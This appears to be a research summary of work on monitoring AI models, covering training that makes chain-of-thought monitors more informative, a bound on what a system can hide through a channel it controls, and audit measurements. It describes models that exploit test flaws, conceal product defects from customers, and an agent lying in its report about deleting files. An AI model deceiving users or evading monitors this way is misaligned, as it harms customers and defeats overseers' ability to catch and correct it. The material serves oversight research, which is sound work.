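One experiment started with a coding model that had already learned to evade a monitor:

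| | Exploits the flaw | Correct | Exploits flagged | False alarms | Information in the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% | 0.001 nats |
| Information reward without the limit | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% | 0.027 nats |
| Information reward with the limit | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% | 0.086 nats |

The last column follows from the average rates in the other columns. The version with the limit gives the most informative flag, but the version without it exploits the flaw least. An overseer who compared only the information in the flag would miss this difference in behaviour.

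The paper distinguishes two ways training can help. Under *revelation*, the model behaves as before but its reasoning shows what it is doing. Under *replacement*, it reasons and behaves differently. In the coding experiment, most of the gain in correct programs came from replacement, because the model shifted to chains of thought that already tended to precede correct code. Revelation raises $I(Y;C|B)$, while replacement may lower it by making misbehaviour rare.

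Another experiment used a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects and to hide its reasons for doing so. After the training, it denied defects in 25% of the relevant conversations, down from 56%, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 40% to 93%. When the researchers ran each scenario four times and scored the worst result, the model still denied the defect in 43% of scenarios, down from 92%.

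The method can also restore reasoning that other training has cut. GPT-OSS-120B had learned to write shorter chains of thought, which lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable they were. On a set of difficult science questions, training with the method recovered 56% of the drop in the average rating and 61% of the drop in the rating for the worst of four attempts, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

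The method also helped monitors on three safety benchmarks, using models that had not been trained to hide anything. Two text monitors and an activation probe became better at predicting whether a response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for safe and unsafe responses) rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. These were controlled experiments, and the paper leaves open whether the gains would persist after later training that rewards evading a monitor.

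### What a system can hide through a channel it controls

Training can make a channel more informative, but it can't guarantee that the system will keep it that way. *What Lies Beyond Perception* examines how much a system could hide if it could choose any reading it liked on one channel. The evaluator sees the readings from every channel and accepts them only if some possible situation would produce all of them.

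By the paper's *redundancy bound*, the system can pass off a situation $s$ as a different situation $s'$ exactly when the controlled channel can distinguish the two and the channels outside its control can't. Suppose an agent writes a report on its work, and a system log that it can't alter records which files it deleted. The agent can lie about why it deleted a file, because the log would look the same whatever the reason, but it can't deny the deletion, because no possible situation fits both the denial and the log.

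An overseer gets this protection only by comparing the channels. If one reviewer reads the report, another reads the log, and nobody compares them, the agent can lie about the deletion too. The other channels must also keep giving their true readings, whatever the agent does to the report.

The bound implies that the overseer can't rely on anything a channel $C$ adds if the system controls $C$ completely and uses that control to mislead. By the paper's earlier criterion, $C$ adds discrimination only where it separates situations that the other channels can't, and those are exactly the situations that the system can confuse through $C$. Another log that the system can't alter would add discrimination of its own and also reduce what the system could hide through $C$.

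A system probably can't fully control its chain of thought. The same computation produces the reasoning and the answer, so altering the reasoning to hide something may also change the answer, and a mismatch between the two can expose the alteration. A probe is outside the system's control only to the extent that the system can't shape the activations the probe reads. Asking the system for a further explanation in the same stream of text adds no independent channel.

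The bound assumes each channel is exact. Noisy channels can disagree even when the system is behaving normally, so the overseer needs to know how often that happens.

### What to measure before and after deployment

Before deployment, the developer can train the system once with $C$ in the reward and once without it, running both long enough for evasion to appear. Each run needs a measure of misbehaviour that is not part of the reward, such as the hidden third test in the coding task. If the system may behave differently when it recognises a test, the measure should also cover cases that look like ordinary use.

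The developer should then record how often the system misbehaves, how often $B$ catches it, and how often $C$ catches what $B$ misses. Comparing $B$'s detection rate between the two runs would show whether pressure from $C$ has weakened $B$. Scoring the worst of several attempts at each task, as well as the average, helps find cases where the reasoning reveals little.

After deployment, the actions that $B$ flags provide a cheap check. The overseer audits them anyway, so it can see what share of the confirmed bad ones $C$ also flags:

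| What has happened | Bad actions that $B$ catches | Share that $C$ also flags |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays the same | 80 | 70% |
| Misbehaviour halves | 40 | 70% |
| All misbehaviour evades $C$ | 80 | 5% |
| Half the misbehaviour evades both monitors | 40 | 70% |

This distinguishes deterrence from evasion of $C$ alone, but the second and fourth rows are identical, so a fall in confirmed misbehaviour may mean either that the system has improved or that both monitors no longer detect half of what it does.

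Random audits of unflagged actions can tell these two cases apart. About 3 of the roughly 9,000 unflagged actions are bad if misbehaviour has halved, and about 53 are bad if half of it evades both monitors. An audit of 500 randomly chosen unflagged actions would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one bad action in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. The audits have to use evidence that the system can't shape, or the same evasion may defeat them too.
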